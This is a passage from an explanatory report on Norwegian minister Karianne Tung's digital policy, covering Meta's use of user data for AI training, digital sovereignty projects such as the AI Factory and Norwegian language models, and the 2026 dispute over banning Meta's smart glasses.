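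Labelling rules could not have helped in Norway's parliamentary election of September 2025, even if Tung had kept to her timetable, because the EU's own labelling duty was still almost a year away. They could help in the local elections of September 2027, but if the bill reaches the Storting that spring, members will have only a few months to pass it and bring the duty into force before the vote.

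## How did she deal with the large technology companies?

Tung often criticised the large technology companies, but she preferred regulating their conduct to banning their products. In June 2024 Meta, the American owner of Facebook and Instagram, was about to train its AI models on European users' posts and photos. Users who did not want this had to find and submit an objection form. Tung asked Meta for a meeting and called for a real and simple way to refuse.

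Meta paused the plan that month, mainly because the Irish data protection authority, its lead supervisor in the EU, had asked it to. Tung's demand for a simple way to refuse was fairly modest, since it would still let Meta train on data from people who never heard about the plan. The stricter option was to make Meta ask each user for permission first. In 2025 Meta went ahead in Europe, again with a form for those who objected.

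She was firmer about children. In Copenhagen, she lobbied for an age limit of 15 for social media, which would keep younger children off the platforms even if their parents consented. Her main reason was the harm she thought screens had already done to children. The children's minister was responsible for the law, and the government consulted on a draft in the summer of 2025.

### Digital sovereignty

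In her May 2025 letter to parliament about Christian Tybring-Gjedde's AI proposals, Stortinget's *Svar på representantforslag* (2025), Tung agreed with him that technology was moving very fast and that the security situation gave reason for concern. She also agreed that Norway therefore had to strengthen its digital sovereignty, meaning its ability to control the digital systems and data it depends on.

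Tung and Tybring-Gjedde differed on the means. Tybring-Gjedde wanted a state fund for AI infrastructure, as well as a Norwegian-owned computing centre and secure cloud for civilian and military use. Tung replied that the government's own projects already amounted to state co-financing of AI. She described a national infrastructure made up of computing power, Norwegian language models, and the authorities that would supervise AI and advise on it.

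When she wrote the letter, the government was still studying how to organise the computing power. That November she visited Olivia, Norway's most powerful supercomputer, for the opening of the AI Factory. Sigma2's *KI-fabrikken* (2025) describes how it works. Sigma2, the national supplier of supercomputing, had mostly served universities. The AI Factory opens its machines and expertise to companies and public bodies, so they can develop AI without buying hardware or building their own specialist team. The Research Council of Norway and the EU fund it, and it belongs to a European network, so the independence it offers is partly European rather than solely Norwegian.

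A new unit at the National Library trains the language models on Norwegian and Sami material, documents the training data and clears the copyright. Meta's 2024 plan had instead left users to object to the use of their data. Tung wanted models that reflected Norwegian and Sami language and society better than the big international ones, and that Norwegian organisations could adapt for their own purposes. In August 2026 she attended the launch of a Norwegian model at the library.

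The national cloud service was the least developed of these projects. It would store information that is not classified but still needs protection under the Security Act. One or a few suppliers would own and run it, and would have to guarantee national control. Tybring-Gjedde had asked for Norwegian ownership, which Tung did not promise. Ownership matters because a foreign-owned supplier is still subject to the laws of its home country, even if its contract requires it to keep the data in Norway.

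Other ministries were responsible for much of this. The research minister contributed the answer on computing and language models, and the National Library belongs to the Ministry of Culture. The Ministry of Justice had commissioned the National Security Authority to study the cloud service. Tung's ministry was in charge of the third part, supervision and advice, which does the least to reduce dependence on foreign suppliers.

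Haraldsen thought Tung had handled digital sovereignty badly and had responded to the challenges from the large technology companies hesitantly and with unclear signals. The projects in her letter weaken his criticism somewhat, since they have institutions behind them and two of the three have produced something. But he had a point about the signals, because Tung was urging the whole public sector to adopt AI quickly, and the tools that public bodies could adopt most quickly, such as Copilot and ChatGPT, came from American companies. Her 80 per cent goal therefore probably increased the dependence she warned about, and she set no target in the letter for reducing it.

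On the day Tung left, Viseth (2026) made a similar complaint about the government as a whole in *Skal han sette på bremsene?* ("Will he put on the brakes?"), saying it had tried both to cheer on the technology companies and to stand in their way. A government can reasonably buy from a company and regulate it at the same time, but it has to decide what to do when the two roles conflict, as they did for Tung in the summer of 2026.

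### The smart glasses dispute

Meta's smart glasses look like ordinary glasses but have a camera, a microphone and a voice-controlled AI assistant. In late June, *Vil ikke forby overvåkningsbriller* ("Won't ban surveillance glasses") (Trong-Johansen, 2026) reported that the government did not want to ban them. Tung thought Norwegian law already protected people well against illegal surveillance. The AI researcher Inga Strümke called the glasses "a bit dystopian".

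Kirsti Bergstø, the leader of the Socialist Left Party (SV), then demanded a ban because she feared a surveillance society. The Consumer Council's Finn Myrstad wanted the government to examine a ban on both the glasses and commercial facial recognition, according to Digi.no's *Forbrukerrådet* (2026). He also wanted opticians to take responsibility, since a ban could take a long time.

On 9 July Tung told Klassekampen that the glasses would not be banned while she was minister (Nag, 2026, *Tung sier nei til brilleforbud*, "Tung says no to a glasses ban"). "We cannot ban everything we don't like," she said, a remark that ABC Nyheter's *Tung* (2026) also reported. She compared the glasses to a knife or a phone, which people can misuse too. She had used the knife comparison about AI in general in New Delhi five months earlier.

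Line Coll, the head of the Data Protection Authority, agreed in Teknisk Ukeblad's *Datatilsynet* that existing rules applied to the glasses, but found it rather passive to leave it at that. She wanted a quick study and suggested that the Storting consider stopping sales in the meantime if it had the legal power to do so. Her agency had not examined whether the EEA rules would let Norway ban the glasses.

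On 10 August, Kristina Fritsvold Nilsen, the editor of both Digi.no and Teknisk Ukeblad, called Tung completely uncritical of the technology giants, "as usual", in *Karianne Tung ser verden gjennom rosenrøde Meta-briller* ("Karianne Tung sees the world through rose-tinted Meta glasses") (Nilsen, 2026). Nilsen's best argument took up Tung's own comparison with knives. Norway does ban knives in public places, and has since 1993, with exceptions for work, outdoor life and other respectable purposes. Threats and violence were already crimes, but politicians added the ban to prevent harm, and it lets the police take a knife before anyone has used it.

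Nilsen thought the same reasoning applied to hidden cameras, because the damage is done once someone has misused a recording. She considered women and children the most vulnerable. She was also moved by an interview with Siri Rudlende, a blind woman whose glasses read text aloud and describe colours. Nilsen wanted to ban the glasses but exempt blind users, much as the knife ban exempts a scout on a hike.

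Tung replied the next day in a Digi.no op-ed, *Vi skal regulere teknologien* (2026) ("We will regulate the technology"). She wrote that she understood people's worries and that Meta had long been bad at protecting privacy, but she thought it wrong to ban the product. The laws on personal data, copyright and crime apply whether someone films with a phone, a pen with a camera or a pair of glasses. She argued that if Norway made new rules for each new product, it would always be regulating yesterday's technology.

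She also wrote that the glasses were useful, especially as a "digital companion" that describes the surroundings to people with impaired sight. Schools, kindergartens and universities could make their own rules, just as the government's new office complex already forbade filming. But she did not want anyone to activate facial recognition in the glasses. She considered a camera that can identify a stranger and connect the face to other information about them completely different from one that only films.

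Her answer on knives was not very convincing. She wrote that a knife ban made sense because the danger is obvious, while nobody developed smart glasses to threaten or kill. But most knives are made for cooking and carpentry, which is why the ban needs exceptions.

Her legal argument also had two gaps. First, as the Data Protection Authority had pointed out, personal data law generally does not cover private individuals' personal use of the glasses. Second, although criminal law still applies, it does little for people who never discover that someone filmed them, which is a particular problem with a camera that looks like something else. The principle that rules should not depend on the device is sound, but it only protects people if someone can notice the offence.

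The second gap was the AI Act, which was not yet Norwegian law. Tung wrote that facial recognition would normally count as high-risk AI, and that the glasses would face strict rules under the act if they fell into that category. Nine days earlier, she had postponed the bill until spring 2027. SV's Mirell Høyer-Berntsen complained that the government seemed to have no plan except to wait for the EU, according to Digi.no's *SV vil forby KI-briller*. She prepared a proposal in the Storting to ban the glasses, with exceptions for people who need them as an aid.

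### From July to August

On 22 August the education minister, Kari Nessa Nordtun, asked municipalities and schools to ban AI glasses in their rules of conduct. Digi.no's *Kunnskapsministeren ber skoler forby KI-briller* (2026) quotes a post in which she wrote that pupils should not have to wonder whether someone is filming them or recording what they say. Tung had already suggested local rules for schools, but Nordtun went further by asking every school in the country for a ban, while Tung had said only that some schools might introduce one.

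Three days later Tung announced that she wanted to regulate smart glasses and similar devices "more strictly than today". Digi.no's *Tung vil ha strengere regulering av smartbriller* (2026) reported that an expert group would propose rules for glasses, earbuds, caps and other everyday things with cameras and AI. She also asked managers in the public and private sectors to consider whether to allow the glasses on their premises.

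Myrstad was glad that the government would look at banning facial recognition in public. Teknisk Ukeblad's *Vil ha strengere regulering av smartbriller* reports that Bergstø found the proposal too weak because hidden recording was also a problem. She wanted the government to consider banning smart glasses and to find solutions for people who need them.

Bergstø's objection was strong. Meta's glasses did not yet have facial recognition, although American media had revealed that the company had worked on it. Banning that function would prevent a worse problem, but it would not address the covert filming that was already possible.

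On 27 August the commentator Hans-Petter Nygård-Hansen (2026) credited Tung with a real change of course in *Karianne Tung har snudd, men Meta har tiden på sin side* ("Karianne Tung has turned, but Meta has time on its side"). He argued that politics suffers when critics treat every change of mind as an admission of error. But he thought she had chosen the slowest tool available. The experts would advise, the ministry would study the matter, and the government would then consult on "possible" proposals before the Storting could pass anything. Meanwhile, more people would buy the glasses and get used to them.

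Tung published another op-ed the same day, replying to Strümke and two other critics who had accused the government of kneeling to Meta. In *Smartbriller og liknende enheter skal reguleres* ("Smart glasses and similar devices will be regulated"), Tung (2026) wrote that there was little point in banning individual products, but that stricter rules were necessary. She was most frightened by the thought of companies linking all the data they already hold about people to facial recognition in the street, and wanted the expert group to look especially at banning this.

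Her words changed on some points and not on others:

| | June and July | 11 August | 25 and 27 August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on the glasses | "Not on my watch" | No | Little point in banning single products |
| Existing law | Protects people well | A strength, because it covers any device | Norway needs stricter rules |
| Facial recognition | The AI Act would strengthen protection | Nobody should activate it in the glasses | Experts should consider a ban |
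| Who should act | The user answers for misuse | Companies must take responsibility too | The state, companies and employers |

Tung did not change her position on banning the glasses. She did change her position, not just her emphasis, on whether Norwegian law was good enough. She would have had no reason to ask experts for stricter rules if she still thought the existing ones protected people well. Tung presented this as continuity, writing that she had said several times that she shared the critics' concerns. She had said so on 11 August, but she was then using those concerns to defend Norway's existing rules.

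Her new position was more consistent with her older principle than her critics allowed. A ban on identifying strangers by their faces would apply to glasses, caps and phones alike, so it would be as technology-neutral as the laws she had defended in July. She did, however, give up the belief that Norway already had enough such rules. Pressure from SV, the regulators and perhaps her own colleague in government probably contributed to this change, since the technology changed very little in those seven weeks.

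### Micaelsen goes further

Tung left office 17 days after she announced the expert group, before it started work. On 15 September her successor, Micaelsen, confirmed that the government was considering a ban on Meta's glasses. He told NRK that he found them "creepy". Einarsdóttir and Tomter (2026), in *Regjeringa vurderer forbud mot Meta-briller* ("The government considers a ban on Meta glasses"), reported that he might make exceptions for blind people. The Norwegian Association of the Blind had opposed a total ban.

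He also explained why a ban was difficult. It was not obvious which law to change or which link in the chain to regulate, from manufacturer to user, and a ban on sales would achieve little if people could buy the glasses legally abroad and bring them home. Tung could have used these arguments in July, and they are better reasons for caution than the claim that existing law was sufficient.

Others had already acted on their own. Oslo banned AI glasses in its schools in September, according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *KI-briller blir forbudt i Oslo-skolen*. In the same article, the city's commissioner for schools, Julie Remen Midtgarden, said an expert group was no answer to parents who wonder whether someone is secretly filming their children. The bank DNB made its own rules because it thought the law was lacking and feared the glasses could pick up customer information or confidential conversations.

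On 5 October Micaelsen proposed a temporary ban on AI glasses in selected places while the experts work on permanent rules. According to Digi.no's *Regjeringen vil ha midlertidig forbud mot KI-briller på utvalgte steder* (2026), these places include parks, beaches, museums, shopping centres, playgrounds, schools, health institutions, and gyms with changing rooms. He promised exceptions for vulnerable groups and some socially useful purposes.

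The news agency NTB wrote that Micaelsen had reached the opposite conclusion to Tung. She had rejected a ban on the glasses three times, and he did accept one. But he kept her expert group, and his proposal still lets people buy the glasses and use them outside the restricted places. It is close to what Nilsen had suggested with her knife comparison, which was to limit where people may carry something, with exceptions for anyone with a good reason.

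Such a ban would also fill part of the gap in Tung's argument, because a lifeguard or a teacher could ask someone to take the glasses off without proving that they had filmed anyone. Someone would still have to recognise the glasses, which look like any other pair. Blind users might also have to explain themselves to strangers, even with an exemption.

On 19 November, when Norway's ban on AI glasses was still a proposal, Meta's product chief for wearable devices said he was "not particularly thrilled" about it. He hoped the government would take account of people who benefit greatly from the glasses (Resvoll, 2026, *Meta om norsk KI-brille-forbud*, "Meta on the Norwegian AI glasses ban").
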